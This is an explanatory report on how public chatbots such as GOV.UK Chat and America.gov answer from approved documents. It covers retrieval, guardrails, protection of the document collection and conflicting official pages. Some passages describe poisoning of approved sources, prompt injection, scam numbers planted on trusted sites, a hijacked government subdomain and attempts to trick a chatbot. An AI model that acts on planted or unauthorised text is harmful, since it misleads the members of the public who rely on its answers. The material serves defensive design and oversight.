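# Grounding public chatbots in approved documents: how it is done, how manipulated sources defeat it, and how to investigate a failure

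## How a chatbot answers from approved documents

Many governments and companies run chatbots that should answer only from documents the operator has approved. The British government launched one, GOV.UK Chat, in its GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026 (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). A user types a question in ordinary language, for instance about free childcare, and gets a short answer with links to the official pages it is based on.

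The standard design for such a service is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search step finds passages in the approved documents, and a language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to produce plausible continuations) writes the answer from them. Without the search step, the model has only its model memory, meaning what it learned in training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three problems with relying on model memory. The model produces confident falsehoods when a question goes past what it reliably learned, its knowledge stops at a training date, and its training did not include an organisation's internal documents. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which gave RAG its name, coupled a model to a searchable index of Wikipedia and showed that replacing the index could update the system's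 knowledge.

### From page to answer

In this example, a city council's chatbot answers residents' questions. The council, its pages, its rules and the scores below are invented. According to one approved page, "Appeal a parking fine", residents have 28 days to appeal.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the approved collection (the set of documents the chatbot may answer from) into passages, also called chunks, which are each stored and retrieved as one unit. Designers split documents in different ways. Lewis and colleagues divided Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. GOV.UK Chat splits pages at their headings so that each passage stays attached to its heading, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). *Developing the NCCoE Chatbot* (Booth, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal chatbot for cybersecurity guidance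 at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its builders first split documents by page because they wanted answers to cite page numbers. If a split separates "You have 28 days to appeal" from the sentence saying which notices the limit applies to, the search can retrieve one without the other.

Next, an embedding model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The NIST chatbot uses embeddings of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get embeddings that point in nearly the same direction. A database stores the embeddings alongside the passages.

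When a resident asks a question, the same embedding model turns the question into a list too, and the software compares it with every stored passage, or uses a faster approximate search. A common measure is cosine similarity. For a question $q$ and a passage $d$,

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the two lists point the same way, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. Doubling the second list to (8, 6) leaves the score unchanged, because the formula divides by length. Lewis and colleagues used only the top of the fraction, the inner product, which would double from 24 to 48. If all the passage lists have the same length, both measures rank the passages in the same order.

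The software then keeps the k passages with the highest scores, a step called top-k retrieval. The council has set k = 5. A resident asks, "How long do I have to appeal a parking fine?"

| Rank | Passage | Cosine similarity | Passed to the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Appeal a parking fine: time limit (28 days) | 0.86 | Yes |
| 2 | Appeal a parking fine: how to send your appeal | 0.81 | Yes |
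| 3 | Pay a parking fine: lower rate if you pay within 14 days | 0.74 | Yes |
| 4 | Parking fines: what happens if you do nothing | 0.69 | Yes |
| 5 | Parking permits: if we refuse your application | 0.61 | Yes |
| 6 | Council tax: challenge your band | 0.47 | No |
| 7 | Libraries: charges for late books | 0.42 | No |

The passage about permits does not help answer the question. It was included because top-k retrieval returns a fixed number of passages regardless of their relevance, so a question on which the council has published nothing would also bring back five. Some operators adjust the ranking before the top k are selected. GOV.UK Chat adds a weighting by document type, which lifts current and relevant guidance above pages that merely resemble the question. A small k may leave out the passage that holds the answer, while a large k brings in more irrelevant passages like the one about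 permits. Booth and colleagues settled on three, and say that when a RAG system fails to answer, the cause is mostly the search, though they give no count.

The chosen passages go into the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer. The context also includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the conversation so far and the question. In its system prompt, the council tells the model to answer only from the passages and to say so when they lack the answer. The NIST chatbot gives its model one passage at a time. The model drafts an answer from the top passage, then revises it as each further passage arrives. The council's chatbot gives its model all five passages together, and the model writes, "You have 28 days to appeal."

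The system adds checks around the model. GOV.UK Chat has a router that sorts incoming messages into categories, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that official guidance can answer, each with a prepared way of responding. It also has two guardrails that can stop an exchange. One checks the question before the model answers, and the other checks the answer before the user sees it. The NIST chatbot uses the same language model again to check whether the passages support its finished answer, and withholds the answer if they do not. Finally, the software shows the sources, so a council resident would see a link to "Appeal a parking fine".

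### What the approved collection can and cannot limit

It is tempting to conclude that a chatbot built this way can only repeat what the documents contain. The mathematics shows why that is wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* writes the probability that a RAG system gives answer $a$ to question $q$, with document collection $\mathcal{D}$, as

$$P(a\mid q,\mathcal{D})=\sum_{d\in\mathcal{D}} P_{\text{model}}(a\mid q,d)\;P_{\text{search}}(d\mid q,\mathcal{D})$$

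The search term, on the right, restricts the sum to documents in $\mathcal{D}$. The other term is still a language model's probability of writing $a$. A passage in the context makes some answers more likely and others less likely, but the formula does not set the probability to zero for an answer that the passage does not contain. The model's design therefore does not force it to use only what the search found.

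Lewis and colleagues measured this at the outset and considered it an advantage. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, their system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. A system that could only copy from the retrieved text would have scored zero on those questions. Their model was tiny by present standards and had no instruction to decline, so the figure doesn't indicate how often a current chatbot strays from its documents. It does show that a model can still answer from memory when the search doesn't find the answer.

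Operators mostly rely on instructions to stop the model from answering from its training data. *GOV.UK Chat*, the official transparency record for the British chatbot, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in October 2025, states that the system "requests" that the model ignore its training data. Booth and colleagues report that a model told to stay within the supplied passages may reply that it found no answer, or may make one up, sometimes even when the passages contain the answer.

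In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five recent models trivia questions, each with a sentence stating a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time when they saw only the sentence and the question. The rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the conversation already contained the model's own answer from memory. A further test showed that changing the instruction alone changed the outcome. The models nearly always followed the document when told to rely only on it, but followed the same document between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge.

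Current models defer heavily to the text they are given, and a plain instruction makes them defer more. This is mostly good news for the council, unless the text is false. The experiment comes from a single-author preprint and used one-sentence documents with no system prompt. It tested passages that contradict the model's memory. It did not test passages that are on the right subject but lack the answer, which is the situation Lewis and colleagues measured. The drop after a prior answer also suggests that, in long conversations, a correct passage may carry less weight if it is retrieved after the chatbot has already answered from memory.

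Not all developers want a model to defer to retrieved text. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) presents a training method that makes a model override retrieved text when its own memory is reliable. On questions the model could already answer unaided, with misleading passages in the context, the method improved accuracy by an average of 22.89% over a comparable training method. That is a sensible aim for a general assistant, but an operator who wants answers only from approved documents wants something close to the opposite. The choice of model therefore partly determines how closely the chatbot follows those documents, before anyone at the council writes a system prompt.

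### Grounded, true, on-policy, cited

People who complain about a chatbot's answer, and people who defend it, often have different faults in mind. Four properties need separating.

An answer is *grounded* to the degree that the passages the model received support the answer's claims. It is *true* if its claims match the facts. It is *on-policy* if the operator's rules allow its source, subject and content. It is *properly cited* if the sources shown to the user support the claims they accompany.

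A grounded answer can still be false if the documents are wrong. Suppose the council shortens the appeal period to 21 days and nobody updates the page. The chatbot will keep answering "28 days", which is grounded, on-policy and properly cited, but false. The British team tests groundedness and factual accuracy as separate criteria in a list of six. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% to 90% in the pilots, with the chatbot drawing only on GOV.UK guidance. Many of the answers marked inaccurate covered only part of the question, so the remaining 10% does not measure how often the model drew on its training instead of the guidance.

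A true answer is not always a good one either. In *Government launches AI chatbot*, the British consumer organisation Which? asked the chatbot whether a person starts paying tax on earning £12,570 a year. The chatbot said no. That is correct, because tax starts just above that amount, but Which? points out that the answer could still mislead someone trying to work out when deductions begin.

Whether an answer is on-policy depends on rules that the user usually cannot see. GOV.UK Chat declines to predict the winner of the World Cup, and nobody would call that an error. The council has rules of its own. Facts about council services must come from the passages, party politics is off limits, and the chatbot may explain everyday words without a source. Crossing groundedness with policy gives four cases:

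| | On-policy | Off-policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | "You have 28 days to appeal." The top passage contains the limit. | The chatbot repeats a councillor's attack on a rival party's parking plan. The retrieved meeting minutes contain the attack, but the rules exclude party politics. |
| **Ungrounded** | A resident asks what "appeal" means, and the chatbot gives the ordinary sense of the word. No passage defines it, and the rules allow the explanation. | The search misses the appeals page, and the model writes "28 days" from memory. The figure is true, but the rules do not allow the source. |

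The bottom right case is hard to detect by checking answers, because a resident who looks up the limit will find that the chatbot was right and have no reason to suspect that it might be wrong next time.

America.gov, a US government chatbot that runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, shows how hard it is to judge from outside whether a chatbot is following its policy. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reports that on 29 September 2026 it contradicted President Trump's claims about the 2020 election. The next morning it refused to tell Lotz who had won, on the ground that it did not provide political commentary. A colleague in Arkansas still got the answer (Biden), and by the time the article appeared Lotz was getting such answers again. The answer was true throughout, but the public could not tell whether it was on-policy or whether the policy had changed.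 The experts Lotz consulted thought that chance might determine whether the chatbot answered a borderline question, that the two models might differ, or that the service might be reusing stored answers. One added that guardrails could be biasing the output towards the president's politics. Nobody could tell which explanation was right without seeing the configuration.

A chatbot can also cite an approved page that doesn't support its claim. Suppose the council's chatbot writes "You have 14 days to appeal" and links to "Pay a parking fine". The link works and the page is approved, but the 14 days mentioned there is the deadline for paying the lower rate, not for appealing. A link shows only that the software retrieved a page, so readers have to open the page to check whether it supports the sentence.

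### Who controls the text the model receives

Text enters the context by three routes, and different people control each.

| Route | What arrives | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The system prompt, and the labels that mark out the passages | The operator's staff and contractors |
| Retrieved documents | The passages the search selects | Anyone who can add or edit a document in the approved collection |
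| User | The question, earlier messages, and any text the user pastes in | Anyone who can open the chatbot |

Model memory is not on the list. It comes from the company that trained the model and affects the answer without appearing in the context.

More people can change the text a chatbot draws on than operators may assume. DSIT explains that GOV.UK's publishing system sends a page to the chatbot's search index whenever somebody publishes or updates it. An official who corrects a page on fishing licences is therefore also writing text that the model may read, perhaps without knowing that the chatbot exists. The same is true of whoever maintains the council's parking pages. Anyone who plants a false time limit there is poisoning the collection, and the chatbot can repeat it with a link to an official page.

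A public chatbot is designed to accept text from users, and some users try to manipulate it. During the two GOV.UK Chat pilots, users made 508 attempts to trick the system into giving an inappropriate or harmful response. The Government Digital Service says the guardrails stopped all of them.

In all three routes, the model receives one long sequence of text. The council's instructions, a parking page and a resident's question differ by their labels and position within it, and the labels are also text. The model has usually learned to give the operator's instructions priority, but that is a trained tendency, much like its deference to passages, and a sentence in a document or a question can also read like an instruction. A prompt injection occurs when the model acts on such a sentence even though its author had no authority to instruct it.

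## Choosing and protecting the approved documents

By choosing which documents the search step can reach, the operator also decides how many other people can supply text to the model. If a council lets its chatbot search the web for parking advice, rather than a database of the council's own 400 pages, it has to trust everyone who writes about parking and not just its own staff.

### Three ways to limit the sources

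The most tightly controlled arrangement is a fixed collection, in which the operator copies chosen documents into its own database and the chatbot searches only that database. Staff can read each document before adding it, keep old versions, and list everything the chatbot could have drawn on at a given date. However, the search cannot find a page that nobody has added, and copies go out of date unless staff update them when the originals change.

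A list of allowed websites takes less work. The software searches or regularly copies whatever appears at the listed addresses, so new pages become available without any effort by the council. But the operator has approved only the addresses, so anyone who can publish there can supply text to the chatbot.

Filtered web search is the broadest option. A search engine covers the open web, and the operator filters the results, for instance by dropping known scam sites or keeping only certain kinds of web address. This gives the best chance of finding something on an unusual question, but nobody can list what the collection contains, and the search company's ranking largely determines which pages reach the model.

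America.gov promises answers "only from official government sources", according to Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*. Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, reports more than 29,000 sources, and Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, quotes the site's claim to turn "29,000 websites into one". If those are whole websites averaging only 100 pages each, the chatbot draws on 2.9 million pages, far more than any team could read. Neither Oberoi nor Scribner explains whether the software searches stored copies or live sites, or who checks a page before the chatbot can use it.

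Even a large official collection has gaps. According to Ross Martin's *Official government AI chatbot to answer tax queries*, from a British tax publisher, GOV.UK Chat uses the guidance that the tax authority HMRC publishes on GOV.UK but not HMRC's manuals, so it is unlikely to help beyond basic tax questions. In Blaze News' *Taxes, licenses, benefits* (2026), a reporter asked America.gov which states require a Social Security number to renew a driving licence, and it could not give a definite answer. The site mostly handles federal questions, but states issue the licences. Gaps like these do little harm if the chatbot tells users about them.

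### How GOV.UK Chat builds its collection

GOV.UK Chat has a fixed collection that updates automatically. According to DSIT's October 2025 transparency record, the process starts with more than 700,000 GOV.UK pages. Software filters these by their metadata (information about a document, such as its type), keeps about 100,000, and splits them into roughly 700,000 passages, or about seven per page. The passages take up 36.9 gigabytes. Their number is close to the original number of pages only by coincidence.

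The filter removes roughly six pages in seven. It mainly protects privacy, by excluding whole documents of types likely to contain personal data, but it also excludes content that would not suit a chatbot. According to the developers' guide *Which GOV.UK Content is used in Chat Search?*, updated in July 2026, a single configuration file sets which content enters the index, and a command prints the list of document types for colleagues who do not read code. Nobody picks the remaining pages one by one, so "approved" here means that a page is of an approved type and that a government publisher put it on GOV.UK.

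Each update from the publishing system reaches the chatbot as a message in a queue. Another developers' guide, *Message Queue consumption*, sets out what the chatbot's software does with each message:

1. It locks the page's address, so that two versions cannot be processed at once and delete each other's passages.
2. It checks whether the index already holds a newer version, because messages can arrive out of order.
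3. It checks that the page has a supported format, is in English and has not been withdrawn. If the page fails, the software deletes any passages it holds from that address.
4. It splits the page into passages and compares them with those already in the index.
5. It creates embeddings for the new and changed passages and stores them.

The third step matters most for safety, because withdrawn advice should disappear from the chatbot without anyone having to remember to remove it. If an error the developers foresaw interrupts the work, the software returns the message to the queue. But after any other error it discards the message, because the developers expect to have to fix the code before a retry could succeed. Until someone intervenes, the index may then keep the old version of the page, even if the publisher has withdrawn it. Developers get a report of the error and can send every live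 GOV.UK document through the queue again, but there were close to a million in July 2024 and this takes a long time.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) reviewed every document type on GOV.UK with its content design specialists, then set the weights that adjust the search ranking. A page's type therefore affects both whether the page enters the index and how high it ranks.

The team could have handed much of this work to Google, whose Vertex AI Search is already used for GOV.UK's site search. The developers considered using it for the chatbot too in March 2025, and *Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval* (2025) explains why they decided against it. Google's service could split pages automatically, but the only setting was passage size, whereas the team's own method follows a page's headings and lets an answer link to the relevant part of the page. The site-search index also contained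 a lot of repeated text. Keeping their own index meant more maintenance and, at low usage, a substantially higher bill. Control over how pages are split is probably worth the extra work and money to an operator who may later have to explain an answer.

DSIT's figures describe a pilot of at most 2,000 users over four weeks, and the record lists no update since its publication. GDS opened the chatbot to all users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026, and more than 7,800 people had used it by the official launch in May. At the launch, GDS wrote of 80,000 pages of guidance, and a day later its engineers wrote of "hundreds of thousands of pages". These figures may count different things, and DSIT says the index changes size daily, so 100,000 is best read as a rough figure for late 2025. The basic restriction had not changed by August 2026, when GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026)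 still called the chatbot experimental and its answers "based exclusively on GOV.UK guidance". A bigger change may come in March 2027, when GDS's *GOV.UK app*, part of a government roadmap, schedules a new technical architecture and "agentic loops", in which a model works through several steps before answering.

### Why an approved website is not approved text

An operator who allows a website is trusting everything that can appear at its addresses, including text written by strangers. The GDS post announcing GOV.UK Chat, on an official gov.uk address, has 16 public comments and replies beneath it. One reader asks whether the photograph on a citizenship form should show the applicant or the referees. Software that accepted every address ending in gov.uk could store this harmless question as government text, along with any wrong answer another reader posted below it. GOV.UK Chat reduces this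 risk by taking its pages from the publishing system instead of collecting whatever it finds at a set of addresses.

In July 2025 the security company ZeroFox reported that scammers had uploaded PDFs with fake customer-service numbers to trusted websites. Its report, *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs*, lists the affected addresses, which include the State of Pennsylvania's gamingcontrolboard.pa.gov and those of several American universities. ZeroFox found dozens of these PDFs on a University of Michigan file-sharing drive, all of which had appeared within 24 hours. The scammers titled their pages as questions and reposted the links on public forums so that search engines would find them.

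ZeroFox concluded that AI assistants were treating the numbers as genuine, partly because assistants such as Gemini and Copilot give extra weight to .gov and .edu addresses. It doesn't explain how it determined that they do this, or how often they repeated a number. Aurascape, another security company, reported more direct evidence in December 2025. According to Gizmodo, in Aurascape's tests the AI search service Perplexity gave a scam number for the airline Emirates, and Google's AI Overviews also gave fake numbers. The scammers' documents matched the likely wording of users' questions and repeated the brand name and number several times.

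Both companies sell protection against this kind of attack. The assistants they describe search the open web, and neither report shows a chatbot with an approved collection repeating a scam number. But in the Pennsylvania case, a rule allowing all .gov addresses would have let the file in.

An outsider can also take over an entire web address. In February 2025 a subdomain of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began to show pages advertising football streams and pornography. *What Does the CDC Have to Do with the English Premier League?*, by the security company Infoblox, explains how it happened. The CDC had created the address ahbazuretestapp.cdc.gov, probably for a test application, and pointed it at a name on Microsoft's cloud service. When the CDC stopped using the application, the Microsoft name became available, but the CDC did not delete the record pointing to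 it. An attacker registered the name and could then show their own pages at the CDC's address without breaking into a CDC computer. The same group also targeted alabama.gov and Australia's health.gov.au, according to Hackread's *Hazy Hawk Attack Spotted Targeting Abandoned Cloud Assets Since 2023*.

The attackers used the CDC's reputation to get clicks from search engines. A chatbot that accepted anything under cdc.gov would have accepted their pages too.

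Syndicated content and stolen accounts are harder to notice because the page is genuine. Suppose the council's parking page displays a box of travel news supplied by a local bus company. The council approved the page, but the bus company can change the text in the box at any time. And if someone steals a parking officer's password, they can edit the appeals page through the normal publishing route. An automatic queue like GOV.UK's would pass that edit to the chatbot like any other.

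Oberoi notes that America.gov accepts PDF uploads from users. A chatbot should use an uploaded file only in the conversation it belongs to. If the software stored the file with the approved pages, any member of the public could add documents to the approved collection.

### Controlling who can change the collection

The most useful protection is a record for every document that the software checks before using the text. The council's record for its appeals page might look like this:

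| Field | Entry for "Appeal a parking fine" |
|---|---|
| Owner | Parking services |
| Who may edit | Two named officers, each with their own account |
| Approved by | A third officer, on 12 March 2026 |
| Version | 7, with versions 1 to 6 kept and dated |
| Hash of the approved text | A string of 64 characters |
| In force | From 1 April 2026, no end date |
| Review by | 1 April 2027 |

If editors have individual accounts rather than a shared password, operators can find out who changed a page. DSIT says that GOV.UK Chat's staff reach its administration system through the government's sign-on service, and that the system logs all access. Operators should log changes to search settings just as carefully, because lowering a page's rank can keep it from the model as effectively as deleting it. As a safeguard, GOV.UK's site search, which is separate from the chatbot, requires a developer to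 apply ranking changes to the live system by hand, although they take effect automatically in the test systems, according to *Boost or demote a document in site search*.

Review before indexing means that a second person reads a change before the chatbot can use it. The checks in GOV.UK Chat's queue cover format, language, status and version, but not whether the text is correct, so any such review has to happen before publication. Review also takes time. If the council cuts the appeal period to 21 days on a Monday and the review lasts until Thursday, the chatbot will give the old limit for three days. A sensible compromise is to let an editor remove a page from the index at once, while additions and changes wait for approval. The chatbot may then have no answer for a few days, but that is better than giving a wrong deadline.

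A hash detects changes that bypass the review. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a text of any length into a string of 64 characters, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and altering a single digit gives a completely different one. The software computes the hash when the officer approves the page, when it indexes the page, and every night afterwards. If the hashes differ, someone has changed the text since its approval, perhaps by replacing a file or writing directly to the database. For pages copied from other websites, the software should hash only the main text, because menus and date stamps change constantly.

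A matching hash shows that the text is the one the officer approved, but not that it is true. If a careless officer approves a page with the wrong time limit, that page still gets a valid hash.

Most edits are routine, and staff who are alerted to every one will soon ignore the alerts. The council could limit alerts to changes without a matching approval, changes to a phone number, deadline or sum of money, and sudden bursts of new files. GOV.UK Chat's software already compares new passages with old ones to avoid redoing work, and an operator could use the same comparison to trigger alerts. ZeroFox recommends that administrators of .gov and .edu sites watch for large increases in uploaded documents and require a login or an anti-bot check before uploads. To deal with hijacked subdomains, Infoblox advises owners to delete address records they no longer use, and points to a Microsoft script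 that finds them.

Version history lets the council restore the last good text after a bad edit. If each version is labelled with the dates it was in the index, an investigator can also find out what text the model could have received on the day of a complaint. An operator relying on other people's websites has that evidence only if the software saved a copy of each page it used.

Expiry dates help catch neglected pages. When a page's review date passes, the software can remove it or ask its owner to confirm it. Removing the page protects residents from outdated advice but may leave a gap over the Christmas holidays, so the choice should depend on how much harm an outdated answer could do. Regularly comparing the index with the list of live pages is also worthwhile, because it would find withdrawn pages that a failed update left behind.

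### When approved pages disagree

Approved documents can contradict each other even when changes to them are carefully controlled. In CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the doctor Céline Gounder describes asking the chatbot 37 questions after its launch on 29 September 2026. She found many answers accurate. Its response to chest pain and a numb left arm began with "Call 9-1-1 now", and its Spanish answers matched its English ones. She gives no overall count of right and wrong answers, so her test cannot give an error rate, but it shows what happens when official pages conflict.

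On vaccines and autism, the CDC's own pages conflicted. In November 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ordered a change to one page, which now reads, "The claim 'vaccines do not cause autism' is not an evidence-based claim." Other CDC pages still report that studies find no link. The chatbot began by noting the conflict and quoted both versions. It mentioned that health officials in New York and Colorado consider the new wording inconsistent with the research, and said it could not verify a single federal conclusion. The controls described above would not have stopped this change, because it came from the head of the department responsible for the page.

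When Gounder asked the chatbot how it chose between sources, it replied that it preferred "the agency that runs the program for a final determination" and, after that, "the most recent official source". This reply is weak evidence of how the operator configured the chatbot, since a model can produce a plausible account of rules that do not exist. But the chatbot's answers on the hepatitis B vaccine did fit the description.

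In December 2025 the CDC stopped recommending a hepatitis B shot for every newborn, following an 8 to 3 vote by advisers whom Kennedy had appointed. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge, Brian E. Murphy, paused that vote, and the earlier recommendation came back into effect. The government has appealed. Gounder asked the chatbot about the newborn shot in three ways. Each time it told her to prefer the December fact sheets and never mentioned the court order. It also described a new childhood vaccine schedule from January, which the same order had paused.

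The chatbot's first rule could not decide between the two recommendations, because the CDC was responsible for both. The chatbot therefore had to choose by date, and the newest page was the wrong one. The order also changed which recommendation applied without anyone having to edit a web page. When that happens, a queue that waits for edits receives no message, and the hash of the December fact sheet still matches.

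Another of Gounder's questions, about insulin, produced an error in the opposite direction. The chatbot said that most plans under Medicare Part D, the federal drug insurance for older people, cap the price at $35 a month, and told her to check for "participating plans". That describes a voluntary pilot from 2021, which about 38% of plans joined. A 2022 law extended the cap to every plan. A preference for recent sources should have favoured the law, but an outsider cannot tell whether the search did not find a page reflecting it or the model did not apply the rule it had described.

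The rules an operator might choose give different results in the two vaccine cases:

| Rule | Newborn hepatitis B shot | Vaccines and autism |
|---|---|---|
| Newest source first | Picks the December 2025 advice, which the court has paused | Tends to pick the wording from November 2025 |
| Owner agency first | Cannot decide, as both recommendations are the CDC's | Cannot decide, as both versions are the CDC's |
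| Legal status first | Picks the earlier recommendation, provided someone has recorded the court order | Cannot decide, as the pages disagree about evidence |
| Show both | Leaves a parent with two recommendations and no way to choose, unless the answer mentions the order | Makes the conflict visible but leaves the user to judge it |

Putting the newest source first works for ordinary updates to a single page. It is risky across different pages, because a recent publication or edit date is little evidence of a page's authority. One of GOV.UK's site-search systems uses dates more cautiously. According to its developers' guide, *Relevancy*, it boosts only announcements for newness, reduces that boost over time, and ranks pages marked as historic lower.

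An "owner agency first" rule, which prefers documents from the agency responsible for the subject, works well for second-hand information. For example, if the council's page for new residents mentions an old parking deadline, the chatbot should use the deadline on the parking department's own page. The operator must record which agency is responsible for which subject, and the rule doesn't help when that agency's own documents contradict each other.

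Putting legal status first is the only one of these rules that would have chosen the right hepatitis B recommendation. It would also help the council. Suppose that in October parking services publishes a page announcing a 21-day limit from 1 November. The correct limit is still 28 days until then, even though the new page is more recent and comes from the right department. A start date in the page's record would show which limit applies. But somebody has to keep such records up to date, and a court can pause part of a policy or reverse itself on appeal. No team could do this by hand for 29,000 websites. An operator could start with medicines, benefits and deadlines, and require the responsible agencies to report court orders that affect their pages.

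Showing both versions is the honest choice when the first three rules leave a real disagreement, as with autism, but even then a user may take two quotations as a sign that the evidence is evenly balanced. The answer should therefore give each page's date and any official explanation of the difference, and the operator should send the conflict to the agency that can resolve it.

Together, these points suggest sorting pages by legal status first, then by ownership, then by date for versions of the same page, and showing both pages only if they still conflict. But this order can only sort pages that the search has found. If five similar fact sheets from December fill the top five places, the older recommendation never reaches the model. The record for a paused page should therefore link to the page that currently applies, so that the software can fetch the current page whenever the search finds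 the paused one.

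## Keeping answers within the retrieved passages

The council's chatbot can give a wrong deadline even if its approved collection is complete, correct and up to date, because the model can write things that no passage contains. Operators therefore put a series of controls between the question and the answer. GOV.UK Chat uses most of the common ones, and each can fail even without an attacker.

### Sorting the question

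GOV.UK Chat's software first checks each question for personal data. According to DSIT, it rejects any question containing text that matches the usual patterns of phone numbers, email addresses or card numbers. This check is predictable, but it would also reject harmless questions, such as one that includes an email address and asks whether it is the right one for appeals.

One guardrail blocks inappropriate questions, and the router handles the others. The router is a language model that picks from a fixed list of response strategies, which the developers set up as tools it can call. The Government Digital Service wants the router to help people ask clearer questions, keep harmful or irrelevant questions away from the answering step, and suggest a next step when the chatbot cannot do what the user asks.

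A model chooses from the fixed list, and it can choose badly. "Should I appeal my parking fine?" is a request for advice. "Can I still appeal if I've paid?" may look like one too, but the council's page could answer it. If the router labels it as advice, the resident gets a polite refusal and never learns that the answer exists. It is worse if a factual question goes down a route meant for small talk, because the model then answers without a search, using only what it learned in training. DSIT says the British team tests its router on questions paired with the correct label, which is the right way to find both kinds of error.

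### Setting a minimum relevance score

Top-k retrieval always returns k passages, even if they match the question poorly. An operator can therefore set a minimum score, so that the software drops weak matches and, if none remain, tells the user it found nothing. Neither the Government Digital Service nor DSIT mentions such a minimum for GOV.UK Chat.

With a minimum similarity score of 0.65, the council's software would have dropped the passage about parking permits, which scored 0.61. But suppose a resident asks how long they have to appeal a bus lane fine, and the council has published nothing on bus lanes. The passage on parking appeals might score 0.79 because the two subjects are so similar, and the model may then reply "28 days". If another resident types "got a ticket, can i fight it", the correct passage might score only 0.58, and the software would drop it. No minimum avoids both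 mistakes, because a similarity score does not measure whether a passage answers the question.

The search can also miss the right passage. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote 700 questions that could be answered from stored pages of the wiki for the computer game Minecraft. For 9% of the questions, a search combining keywords and embeddings failed to place the intended passage in its top five results. Their collection had 11,612 passages, and GOV.UK Chat's has about sixty times as many. GOV.UK Chat's search doesn't necessarily miss more often, but its collection has far more near matches that could push the right passage out of the top results.

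### Telling the model to use only the passages

Once the passages are in the context, the main control is a sentence in the system prompt. It works better than one might expect.

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two models short reference texts and three-part questions, where the text usually covered only some of the parts. One question asked whether visa applicants must pay Britain's health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the family is covered. Each model answered 30 combinations of question and text five times each. With no instruction on how to use the text, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the text did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small and older model, did so on 90%. When Mohammadi added an instruction to answer only from the text and to say so where it did not cover part of the question, the rates fell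 to 0% and 6%.

After that, the models rarely invented facts, but they still overstated the text. One model was given a passage stating that "many job sites prohibit bots" and, when asked whether bots were allowed, answered with a flat "No". Given a passage stating that most courses require an English score of 6.5, a model told the student they needed 6.5. The council's chatbot could similarly turn "we reply to most appeals within 56 days" into "you will get a reply within 56 days". A resident who compared that answer with the linked page might not notice the difference.

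One person ran this pilot, wrote the cases and labelled the sample of answers used to check the scoring, and neither model is among the strongest of 2026. But the main result agrees with Jeripity Venkata's experiment on larger models, where an instruction to use only the document made all five follow it. That instruction is also the easiest control for an operator to add.

GOV.UK Chat's prompt contains such an instruction and also controls the format of the input and output. Each passage arrives as a JSON object (text divided into labelled fields) that includes a description of the page and the headings above the passage. In the council's case, the headings would help clarify a sentence such as "You have 14 days", which could be mistaken for an appeal deadline without the heading "Pay at the lower rate".

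The model's output is JSON as well, so the software can check it before showing anything. The council could require fields for the answer, the passages used, and any part of the question left unanswered. Some systems also prevent the model from producing text that breaks the format. But enforcing a format only guarantees that the fields exist. A model can still fill in "answer" with a wrong number and "passages used" with a passage it did not use.

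Requiring citations has the same weakness. The Government Digital Service reports that its work on the prompt and format helped make the model cite the pages it uses and avoid inventing links. An operator can also have the software reject any citation to a passage that the search did not return. This check blocks invented links, but a model can still write a figure from memory and cite the closest retrieved passage for it.

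### When the passages fall short

An instruction to stay within the passages does not specify what the model should do when they lack the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient for a question if the information in it supports a plausible, definite answer. That answer need not be true, so a page with an outdated deadline is sufficient context for a question about the deadline.

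Passages related to a question are often insufficient to answer it. If a passage says that Ali lives in Paris, and the question is which country he lives in, the context is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. If another passage mentions that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the context becomes sufficient. The passages can also lack a fact needed for an intermediate step in the reasoning. Mohammadi's question about the health surcharge had a similar gap. One text said that applicants pay the surcharge and that their family has the same entitlement as they do, but it didn't say what the entitlement was, so it didn't support the tempting conclusion that healthcare is free for all of them.

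Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether the context was sufficient to answer each question, and it agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. They then used it to sort questions from three public test sets. In one set, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient context. When the context was insufficient, models tended to give wrong answers more often than they declined to answer. They also gave correct answers 35% to 62% of the time, partly from memory and partly by luck, since a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time.

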